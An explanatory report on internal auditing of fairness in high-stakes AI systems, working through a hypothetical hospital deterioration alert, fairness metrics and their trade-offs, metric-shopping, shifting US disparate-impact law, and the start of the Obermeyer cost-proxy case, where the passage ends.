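# Internal Audit of Fairness in High-Stakes AI Systems

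## What internal audit is and how it differs from testing and validation

In internal audit, a team that works inside an organisation and reports to its board examines the organisation's risks and its measures against them. The discipline dates from the 1930s, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions. Hospitals, lenders, employers and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to treat, lend to, hire or support. They often set a fairness objective, which states what they will achieve in how their system treats different groups or individuals, and internal auditors can check whether they have met it.

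### High stakes, and why reliability does not settle fairness

A high-stakes system is an AI system whose errors can harm people's health or deprive them of liberty, income, housing or access to services. The stakes depend on the use, since the same algorithm might pick out cats in one product and tumours in another. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) compares two invented clients of a software firm. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm can break up a family and a miss can leave a child injured or dead. The other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, where the worst outcome is a dissatisfied customer. The booth can still be unfair, because it may fail more often for autistic people or for people from cultures with different smiling habits, but those failures don't put anyone's home or family at risk. The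 high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act include healthcare, employment, education, law enforcement and government services such as welfare, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

Suppose a hospital's data science team has built an alert for patients on its wards. Every hour, the software uses the pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and nursing notes in each patient's electronic record to compute the chance that the patient will deteriorate, meaning need intensive care or die within a day. If the chance is above a set threshold, the software pages a rapid-response team of doctors and nurses. The hospital's stated fairness objective is that the alert should serve patients who need an interpreter as well as it serves everyone else.

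Suppose that 1,000 patients deteriorate in a year and the alert pages the team in time for 800 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it catches, is then 80%, which is what the designers specified. But the alert caught only 136 of the 200 patients who needed an interpreter, or 68%, compared with 664 of the other 800, or 83%. This might be because patients who cannot easily describe breathlessness to a nurse have less detailed nursing notes, which give the software less information. The alert still meets its specification, so a monthly report of overall sensitivity would not reveal the gap.

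Raji and colleagues illustrate this point with a power plant, which can produce electricity consistently while it pollutes its surroundings. They conclude that organisations need a separate governance structure to judge whether a system meets ethical expectations. Sensitivity by language group could be added to the ordinary quality tests, and the paper does allow for an ethical evaluation inside the quality assurance workflow. But engineering tests cannot settle which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate or where to set the threshold, because these are choices about values. A lower threshold, for example, catches more patients but also sends more false pages to a tired team.

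### The audit function, the board and the three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), founded in 1941, is the profession's main association and reports more than 265,000 members in *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). It defines internal auditing as an independent, objective assurance and advisory service that helps an organisation evaluate and improve its governance, risk management and controls. A control is any action people take to manage a risk and make the organisation more likely to reach its objectives. At the hospital, one control might be a rule that nobody changes the alert's threshold without the clinical safety office's signature.

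Assurance is a conclusion, backed by evidence, on whether a stated claim or control holds. If an auditor checks all fourteen threshold changes from the past year, finds a signature for each and reports this to the board, the board has assurance that the office followed the sign-off rule. It does not yet have assurance about fairness, because all fourteen signed changes could still be unfair. Advice is a different service. An auditor who helps the office write a better rule has not concluded whether the old one worked.

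Boards need this help because they see little for themselves. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, observes that many board members work part-time and rely on what senior managers tell them, and that a manager whose career would gain from a launch may play down its risks. Boards therefore often have an audit committee, made up of a few board members, to which the head of internal audit reports. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer, a senior manager, tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that account.

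Schuett warns that "internal audit" also has a looser meaning, which covers any audit an organisation carries out on itself, regardless of who does it or who receives the result. Much of the writing on AI uses the phrase this way. For instance, in the audit that Raji and colleagues propose, employees examine a product before launch and work through the findings with the product team, and the audit could be completed without any board member hearing of it. The internal audit function, in the narrower sense, is a team that reports to the board and gives independent assurance about how the organisation controls its risks.

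To place that team among its neighbours, the IIA uses its Three Lines Model. The scheme came out of financial services. The software firm Protecht, in *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), traces it to a British regulator's remark in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", and the IIA made it widely known from 2013. The IIA (2026) published the current version on 8 July, with the core structure unchanged. Each line is a role, and all three operate at the same time:

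- **First line:** those who build and run the system and own its risks. At the hospital these are the data scientists, the ward managers and the rapid-response team.
- **Second line:** those who oversee risk, with expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Here that is the clinical safety office, whose statisticians review the hospital's models and whose lawyers write its AI policy.
- **Third line:** the internal audit function, which gives the board independent assurance about the work of everyone else.

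The risk commentator Norman Marks thinks the 2026 wording has made the second line too vague to be useful. He argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that information security and finance departments fit two lines at once because they both run controls and advise others on them. The criticism is fair, but it has limited relevance to a fairness audit because the people who run the alert and the people who oversee its risks all belong to management. The IIA acknowledged in its earlier paper on the model that overseers are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. An audit depends on the separation between auditors and management, and auditors must not give assurance on work for which they are or recently were responsible.

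### Five kinds of check on one alert

An organisation may test, validate, monitor and assess a system before an internal audit begins. These activities and the audit overlap in technique, and each might produce the same table of sensitivity by language group. They differ in who does the work, when, against what standard and for whom.

| Activity | Who | When | Against what standard | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
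| Developer testing | The builders, often with users | During development | The design specification | The builders and the system's owner |
| Validation | Experts other than the builders, usually in risk management | Usually before first use, and again after important changes | The intended use | The managers who approve the system |
| Monitoring | Those who run the system, with risk staff | Throughout its use | The performance expected at approval | The managers responsible for it |
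| Impact assessment | The organisation that develops or uses the system | Before first use, with later updates | Usually no pass mark: who could be affected, and how | Decision-makers, sometimes a regulator |
| Internal audit | The internal audit function | At any stage, by its own plan | The organisation's stated objectives and policies, and outside rules | The board, through its audit committee |

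Banks have had formal guidance on the first three activities for years, most recently in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a non-binding text for large US banks. **Developer testing** checks whether a model performs as intended. The hospital's data scientists would keep last year's patients out of the training data, run the alert on them and count hits and misses. They might discover that one laboratory reports a value in different units. They know the system better than anyone and also have the largest stake in its launch.

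**Validation** is expert review of whether a model works as intended, by people other than its developers. It covers the reasoning behind the design as well as the results. A statistician from the clinical safety office might notice that the developers taught the software to predict recorded transfers to intensive care, as a stand-in for needing it. If doctors are slower to transfer patients who need an interpreter than others with the same illness, the records understate how often those patients deteriorate. Even a careful test against the same records would then miss the problem. But what validators look for depends on their instructions. The Federal Reserve defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so harm to a group of loan applicants counts as model risk only to the extent that it costs the bank money.

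After the alert goes live, the hospital may switch to new record software or start to admit patients from a district where few people speak the main language. **Monitoring** is the continuing check that a system still performs as expected under such changes. Each month, a clerk or a program would count how many patients deteriorated and how many of them the alert caught. These counts reveal a fairness problem only if someone has decided to split them by group.

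An **impact assessment** examines how an AI system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society at large (ISO, 2025). The hospital would ask about interpreters, but also about patients on other wards who wait because a false alarm has called the team away. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, find such assessments more open-ended than audits, which compare a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. An alert that counts as a medical device may fall outside this requirement.

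The **internal audit** starts with what the hospital promised. The auditors check whether anyone turned "serve as well" into an acceptance criterion, meaning a fairness objective whose measure, groups, threshold, data and period were fixed before anyone saw results. They also check whether the statistician's review happened before launch, whether the data scientists acted on the point about transfers, and whether the monthly count includes every patient who deteriorated or only those the team reached. If nobody at the hospital ever split the figures by language, the auditors have two findings to report, the gap between 68% and 83% and the lack of any control that would have shown it.

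The Federal Reserve says internal audit should generally not duplicate development or validation, but should judge whether that work is rigorous and effective. This is sensible, because auditors who rebuilt every model would need a second data science team and would end up defending their own designs. It leaves open how much auditors must check themselves. An auditor who only reads the validators' report repeats any error in it, so auditors will usually need to trace a sample of patient records by hand from the bedside to the dashboard.

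*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes a distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. In the paper, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and is somewhat punitive, while assurance covers both process and outcomes throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. In the IIA's usage, assurance is what an audit provides, and an internal audit may examine process and outcomes at any stage. Much of what the paper calls assurance is therefore ordinary work for an internal auditor, though Kim and colleagues prefer to give it to outsiders.

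### The organisation's own auditor, the hired outsider and the uninvited one

The hospital's internal audit function could examine the alert, the hospital could pay a consultancy to do it, or a newspaper could investigate without asking permission. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls these first-party, second-party and third-party audits respectively, and defines a third-party auditor as one with no contract with the developer. Other definitions of "third-party" differ. Raji and colleagues (2022) include the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. They add that, by convention, investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits. Kim and colleagues apply "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include the hospital's own auditors.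 Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system has passed a "third-party audit" unless they know who paid for the audit and who could stop its publication. External audit is the broader term for any audit by a body outside the organisation, whether or not the organisation hired it.

The three kinds of auditor have different levels of access. Uninvited outsiders have made some of the best-known discoveries, such as the news organisation ProPublica's finding of racial bias in COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending. They usually work from a system's outputs, without its training data or earlier versions. Researchers tested commercial face analysis software this way and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The hospital alert has no public interface, so an outsider would need patient records even to begin. A hired auditor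 sees what the contract allows, and the client may control what the public learns. The organisation's own auditors can have access to everything, including the staff who made the decisions. However, Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with anyone outside, and that the public has little trust in them.

### What AI auditing took from older industries

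Internal audit comes from finance, where the audit team has free access to records and people and must gather enough evidence to support its conclusions. Raji and colleagues (2020) recount that when companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and checked "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new US law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. Judging the hospital alert only from its pages and outcomes is like the earlier practice, because it leaves the system itself unexamined.

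The same paper takes three tools from aerospace, where commercial flying had reached about one accident per two million flights. Checklists remind designers of known failures, and they work better with open questions than with boxes to tick. Traceability means that an auditor can follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, a team lists in advance how a design could fail, what would follow and what would prevent it. For the alert, one entry might be a missing note about breathlessness that leads to a low score and a late page. The remedy might be a structured question at admission, asked through an interpreter.

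Internal audit takes the idea of a paper trail from the medical device industry. Under the US rules that Raji and colleagues describe, a manufacturer must state a device's intended use, which determines how strict its design controls must be. A deep brain implant needs much stricter controls than a tongue depressor. The manufacturer also keeps a design history file, which records the reviews, tests and changes at each stage of development, and monitors the device for safety problems after it is sold. An auditor with such a file for the alert could see who chose to have it predict transfers to intensive care, and whether anyone objected.

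These methods assume written requirements and slow, documented steps. AI teams tend to work in fast cycles and often never write the requirements down, so auditors may first have to reconstruct the missing documents with the engineers. Parts of a learned model are also hard to isolate. A mechanic might replace one valve and test only that valve, but new training data that helps patients with an interpreter can shift everyone else's scores, so all groups need to be checked again after a repair. AI failures can also take longer to discover. Investigators learn of a plane crash within hours, whereas the hospital could run its alert for years at 68% and 83% before anyone counted patients by language.

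## Writing a fairness objective that an audit can check

The hospital promised that its alert would serve patients who need an interpreter as well as it serves everyone else. Auditors cannot test this promise as written because the hospital didn't specify how to measure how well the alert serves patients. One auditor might count the deteriorating patients the alert missed, while another might count false alarms. They could reach opposite conclusions from the same records without either making a mistake. "The system should be fair" is even vaguer because it doesn't name the groups to compare.

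Many organisations start from sentences like these. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 initiatives that had published AI principles, and they acknowledge the criticism that such principles are vague and provide little accountability. When they apply their own audit method to the invented photo booth, they find that its uneven performance endangers the firm's principle of justice, fairness and non-discrimination. But nobody could tell whether the booth had met that principle, because it contains no figure.

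### The main measures

Group B consists of patients who need an interpreter, and group A consists of everyone else. In one year, 800 of the 8,000 patients in group A deteriorate, as do 200 of the 1,000 in group B, so the base rates are 10% and 20%. Group B's rate might be higher because people who struggle with the language come to hospital later in an illness.

Now suppose the data scientists have repaired the alert. It catches 80% of deteriorating patients in both groups, and in both groups 40% of its pages concern a patient who really does deteriorate. Every patient then falls into one of four boxes:

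| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, and the alert paged the team (true positives, TP) | 640 | 160 |
| Deteriorated, but no page (false negatives, FN) | 160 | 40 |
| Stable, but the alert paged the team (false positives, FP) | 960 | 240 |
| Stable, and no page (true negatives, TN) | 6,240 | 560 |

Four common measures are simple ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
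|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all patients who get the favourable decision, here a visit from the team | (TP + FP) / all patients | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity: share of deteriorating patients whom the alert catches | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate: share of stable patients who set off a false alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 13.3% | 30% |
| Precision: share of pages that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |

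The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so group A's is 20/40, or 0.5. Researchers call equal selection rates statistical parity. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that equalised odds means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates.

The right measure depends on who gets hurt and how. Selection rates suit hiring, where nearly every applicant wants the job and the employer never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Sensitivity suits the alert, because a missed patient may die. False positive rates matter most when a false flag harms the person flagged, as when a welfare office wrongly suspects a claimant of fraud. Precision matters to whoever has to respond, because if pages about one group are usually wrong, nurses may respond to them more slowly.

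**Calibration** concerns the risk score that the software computes before applying a threshold. A score is calibrated if, in each group, a fraction s of the patients with score s deteriorate. For example, about 30 of every 100 group A patients with a score of 30% should deteriorate, and the same should hold for group B. An alert based on a calibrated score can still miss many people in group B, because sparse nursing notes may leave most of their scores close to the average and below the threshold.

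**Worst-group performance** is the lowest value of a chosen measure across all groups. Before the repair, the alert's worst-group sensitivity was 68%. Worst-group performance is convenient when there are a dozen languages to compare instead of two groups. The hospital could also narrow the gap between groups by making the alert worse for group A, but that would not improve worst-group performance.

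**Counterfactual fairness** is about individuals. It requires that a patient's score stay the same if the patient had belonged to the other group and everything that follows from membership had changed too:

score(patient, if in group A) = score(patient, if in group B)

Deleting the language field from the data does not achieve this, because short nursing notes still indicate who needed an interpreter. Ferrara adds that equal outcomes don't guarantee equal treatment either. A model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, and the two effects can cancel out in the totals. Auditors cannot observe the alternative patient, so they need a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what would have been different. For instance, the notes would probably have been longer, but it is less clear whether the patient would have come to hospital earlier. Two reasonable models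 could produce different verdicts, so counterfactual fairness is more useful for investigating a gap than for deciding whether a system passes the audit.

### Why the measures conflict

The repaired alert has equal sensitivity and equal precision for both groups, but it raises a false alarm for 30% of group B's stable patients and 13.3% of group A's. Ordinary engineering will not remove this difference, as a short derivation shows. Let p be a group's base rate and N its number of patients.

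1. The group has p × N deteriorating patients, so the alert produces sensitivity × p × N true positives.
2. For each true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false ones. At 40% precision this is 0.6/0.4, or three false pages for every two correct ones.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives.
4. The false positive rate (FPR) is that number divided by the group's stable patients, (1 − p) × N. N cancels out.

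The result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

For group A this gives 0.1/0.9 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.8 = 0.133, and for group B 0.2/0.8 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.8 = 0.30. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes from the base rates.

The hospital could insist on a false positive rate of 13.3% for group B as well, but it could not then keep both sensitivity at 80% and precision at 40%. If it kept sensitivity at 80%, precision in group B would rise to 60%, and a page would indicate a different risk of deterioration in each group. If it kept precision at 40%, sensitivity in group B would fall to about 36%, and the alert would catch 71 of the 200 deteriorating patients and miss 129.

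Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated in each group, its averages cannot match across the two groups both among people who will have the outcome and among people who will not, unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

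These results rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but the gaps on several measures can still be small. A more accurate alert would reduce the conflict because false alarms would become rare in both groups. The hospital has to state which measure comes first. Sensitivity is the sensible choice here, since a false page usually leads to an unnecessary examination, while a missed case can be fatal. The hospital should also report the false positive rates to its board, because 240 false alarms among 800 stable patients means many people are woken at night by a team they cannot talk to.

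### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical threshold in this field comes from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, under which the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 45%/60%, or 0.75, and the agencies are likely to question the employer.

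The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding where to look. The agencies could still act on a smaller difference if it was statistically and practically significant, and could disregard a larger one if it was based on only a few people. An employer that hires four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

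The rule works poorly for other measures and in other settings. Before the repair, the ratio of group B's sensitivity to group A's was 68/83, or 0.82, which would pass. But the alert missed 32% of deteriorating patients in group B and 17% in group A, almost twice the rate. The same data can look acceptable or alarming depending on whether the ratio compares successes or failures. The repaired alert has the opposite problem. Its impact ratio of 0.5 would fail, which would suggest that group A gets too few visits. But group A has fewer patients who deteriorate, and visiting more of its healthy patients would help no one.

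### An acceptance criterion for the alert

An acceptance criterion has five parts, plus a date of approval to show that it came before the results. Each part removes a choice that someone could otherwise make later to suit the outcome:

- **Measure:** the quantity and its formula. "Accuracy" would let the hospital average misses with false alarms.
- **Groups:** who belongs to each, and which record decides it.
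- **Threshold:** the value at which the system fails.
- **Data:** which cases count. If the hospital counted only patients whom the team reached, it would leave out the misses.
- **Period:** the start and end dates, so that nobody can stop counting after a good month.

For the alert, the criterion might read:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, the alert's sensitivity for patients whose admission record shows a need for an interpreter must be within 5 percentage points of its sensitivity for all other patients. The calculation includes every ward patient who died or needed intensive care, whether or not the rapid-response team attended, and a case counts as a success only if the page came before that outcome.

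The original alert clearly fails, with a gap of 15 points. Closer results need more care because group B has only 200 deteriorating patients, so chance alone can move the figure by several points.

The criterion also has a loophole. An alert that caught 73% of group A and 68% of group B would pass, even though it became worse for one group and no better for the other. A second condition can close this loophole, for example by requiring overall sensitivity to stay at the 80% in the design specification. With this mix of patients, the two conditions together guarantee a sensitivity of at least 76% for group B.

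### How close is close enough, and who decides

Raji and colleagues ask, on behalf of the engineers who receive an audit finding, how close to parity a system that performs unequally across groups must come before it is acceptable. The same question applies to choosing 5 points rather than 2 or 10. They point out that safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate, and suggest that people who work on AI ethics could develop similar standards, though they call this a challenging problem. They offer no number, and no general number could be right, because the harm a gap causes depends on how the system is used. In a photo booth, for example, a 5-point gap means a few spoiled pictures.

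Converting percentage points into patients makes the gap easier to judge. Group B has 200 deteriorating patients a year, so each point is two patients. With a gap of 5 points, the alert misses ten people a year whom it would have caught at group A's rate. With the original gap of 15 points, it missed thirty. Someone has to decide whether ten is tolerable, and how much the hospital would have to spend or how many extra false pages it would have to accept to reduce that number to four.

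The board, or a clinical committee with its authority, should set the threshold because it answers for the hospital's care. It should first hear from the data scientists and ward staff. The data scientists know what is feasible, but they have a reason to prefer a threshold they can already meet. The auditors should not set it, because they would later be judging their own number. Raji and colleagues add that nobody can choose between false positives and false negatives until the organisation has stated its values.

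Patients should be part of this discussion for practical as well as moral reasons. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review of a system, because developers build in assumptions they cannot see. At the hospital, former patients and interpreters might explain that relatives often translate at admission, so the clerk never records a need for an interpreter and those patients end up in the wrong group under the criterion. Deaf patients who use sign language might ask why the hospital had not thought of them. Patients could also say whether they fear a missed page more than a night-time visit in a language they don't speak.

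Consultation can easily become a formality. Five invited patients do not represent a thousand, and a committee can listen to them without changing anything. The hospital should therefore record what they asked for and why it did or did not agree, so that an auditor can check how it responded.

### Choosing the measure after the results

If a manager chooses the fairness measure after seeing the table, the report contains almost no information, because a favourable measure is nearly always available. For the repaired alert, a manager who wants good news can accurately report equal sensitivity. Critics can just as accurately report that false alarms are more than twice as common in group B, or that group A gets half as many visits per patient.

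*Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers analyse data in many ways and publish only the results that look statistically significant. The paper distinguishes inter-metric fairness hacking, in which the analyst searches for a flattering measure, from intra-metric fairness hacking, in which the analyst keeps the measure but adds or drops groups. The hospital would be doing intra-metric hacking if it reported sensitivity by sex and age but left out language. According to the paper, remedies for p-hacking also work against dropping groups, but remedies for searching among measures are still at an early stage.

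Its most famous example is the dispute over COMPAS, the software courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, black people were more often wrongly labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. It seems harsh to call this reply a hack, because equal precision is a respectable goal and base rates in the data differed, so by Chouldechova's identity both sides could be right about their own figures. But no court had fixed a measure in advance, so each side could pick its own.

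A fixed fairness measure is not enough if developers can search through many models until one looks fair on the sample at hand. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe how firms can do this by design or by accident. They trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, and repeated this on ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was the least fair on average, with a gap of about 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, which made it look like the fairest of the four.

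A model's fairness gap can also widen when the model is used on new people. In another test by Black and colleagues, the logistic regression model had a gap of 8.7 points in the part of Boston where they trained it and 30.6 points in a different part. They recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. For the hospital, this means testing the alert on patients from the wards where it runs, leaving out any whose data the data scientists used to build or choose it. Auditors should also ask for the log of abandoned analyses, because a criterion dated 1 December is worth little if a test in November had already shown which measures the alert would pass.

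### Does an audit against self-chosen objectives prove anything?

A sceptic may object that even a perfectly registered criterion is one the organisation chose for itself. Suppose one hospital promises a gap of no more than 20 points and achieves 15, while another promises no more than 5 and achieves 7. The first passes and the second fails, although the second hospital's patients are much better off. On this view, an internal audit certifies only that an organisation kept its own promise, and it rewards organisations that promise little.

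The objection is correct about an audit that stops at the comparison, but auditors can also examine how the organisation chose the objective. They can read the minutes to see who approved the 20 points, when, and which test results were available. They can ask which other measures and thresholds the committee considered, what the patients said, and whether similar hospitals do better. Auditors could then give the first hospital's board a far more informative finding than a pass. They might report that the alert met its objective, and that a week after a trial had shown 15 points, management set the objective at 20 and recorded no reason.

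The objection is still partly right. Auditors can show that a choice was careless or convenient, but they have no special authority to say that 5 points is right and 8 is wrong. They also work for the organisation. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. Anyone who reads that a system "met its fairness objective" should therefore ask to see the objective. An outside standard would help more, and the obvious place to look is the law.

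### How legal duties limit the choice

Under some laws, an organisation cannot choose the measure. In US employment law, the doctrine of disparate impact makes it possible for a practice to be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where an employer had required a school diploma and an intelligence test that had little to do with the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

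The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The complaining party must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

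The third step matters a great deal for AI. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) gives the example of a rejected credit applicant who produces a scoring model that is as accurate as the lender's but has a smaller gap in selection rates between men and women. The lender can then be liable. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that such a model almost always exists, because many models can solve the same prediction problem equally well. So a lender that met its objective of equal sensitivity might still have to defend its selection rates in court. Its auditors would want to know whether anyone had looked for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

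The federal government has been withdrawing from the disparate-impact doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14281 set out to eliminate liability under it as far as possible. The Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, and the Education Department followed in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

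The main development for hiring was the legal counsel's opinion that the Justice Department issued on 9 June 2026. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, a hiring test is presumed job-related, an employer needs only a rational business purpose, and disparate impact serves only to uncover practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. The federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own regulations effective 31 July, according to the employment law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC planned to rescind them with a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

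Title VII still applies. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can bring these claims, and the National Law Review observes that some states and cities are tightening their own rules. A few, including New York City, require bias audits of hiring software. The legal position may change again, because a disparate-impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

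The two sides disagree about what the doctrine makes employers do. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that it pushes them to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, replies in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law sets a simple test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows adds that this is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable when software rejects people for reasons the employer cannot explain.

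An employer whose objective is equal hiring rates by race invites the government's objection. The opinion also treats even neutral changes as discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. But an employer that ignores a large gap risks a private lawsuit. The safer objective is probably to measure selection and error rates for every group, investigate any gap above a set size, and require evidence that the tool predicts job performance. Measurement is still useful under the opinion, which accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination.

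The hospital's patients are not its employees, so Title VII does not cover the alert. If the hospital takes federal money, it falls under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin, and the need for an interpreter is often linked to national origin. The Justice Department now reads Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination. Under that reading, a gap that arose from sparse nursing notes would be hard to challenge, so the hospital's own 5-point promise matters more.

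In this unsettled period, lawyers advise continuing to collect the data and keeping records that show why a tool is valid. The National Law Review also suggests that employers route such analysis through their lawyers, so that opponents in a lawsuit cannot easily obtain it. That may be prudent, but internal auditors need to see the same analysis and should agree on access with the lawyers before the first test.

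## What a fairness audit can validate and what it cannot

Suppose the hospital runs the repaired alert throughout 2027. In January 2028, management tells the board that the alert caught 80% of deteriorating patients in each language group and so met its acceptance criterion. The data scientists got these figures by running the year's stored records through the software again and counting the pages it would have sent. The board asks internal audit whether it can rely on the report.

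A simple "yes" would assert five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and any one can be false while the other four are true.

| Claim | Questions to ask | Evidence that would answer them |
|---|---|---|
| The objective was suitable, and the right people approved it | Would meeting it give patients what the hospital promised? Who approved it, and what did they know at the time? | Minutes, dated drafts, patients' comments, incident reports |
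| The data and the target variable measure what they should | What does the software really predict? For which patients might the record differ from the truth? | Definitions in the code, a second measure of the same thing, doctors' rereading of patient charts |
| The reported test results are correct | Can someone else reach the same figures? Which patients and which software version do they cover? | Raw records, analysis code, version history, an independent recalculation |
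| The safeguards work in practice | Does each control run, and does anyone act on it? | Logs, observation on the wards, deliberate test faults |
| The live system treats people as the objective requires | Which patients did the alert and the team reach, and when? | Logs of pages sent, arrival times, outcomes, interviews with patients and staff |

### A suitable objective

The hospital's criterion counts a page as a success if it comes before the patient dies or needs intensive care. A page five minutes before that point counts as much as one five hours before. Suppose the typical warning is four hours for most patients but forty minutes for those who need an interpreter, because the software detects their decline only once their pulse and blood pressure are abnormal. The team can do much less in forty minutes. The alert would not serve these patients as well as the hospital promised, even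 if everything in management's report were accurate.

Auditors can find this problem by comparing the criterion with the promise and asking ward doctors how much warning they need. They can then report that nobody considered the length of the warning. Approval of the criterion is easier to check. If the head of data science signed it on behalf of a clinical committee that never met, the approval was improper even if the 5-point threshold was sensible.

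### Data that measure the right thing

A target variable is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. The alert's developers used recorded transfers to intensive care, and management took its count of 200 deteriorating patients in the interpreter group from the same records. Suppose that doctors kept another 50 patients in this group on the ward who were just as ill. If the alert paged the team for 15 of them, it caught 175 of 250, or 70%. Management calculated its 80% correctly, but from an incomplete list of patients. If the records for everyone else are complete, the real gap is 10 points, twice what the criterion allows.

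To find this, the auditors need a second measure of deterioration that does not depend on the decision to transfer. They could ask doctors to reread a sample of charts and judge from the vital signs who needed intensive care, without knowing the patient's language or whether the alert had fired.

### A health programme that predicted cost in place of need

The best-documented failure of this kind is in American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to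 predict total medical costs the following year. The health system in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

The researchers had the scores, inputs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score, first on costs and then on health, in the year the score was meant to predict.

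The algorithm looked fair when patients were compared on cost, but not when they were compared on health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

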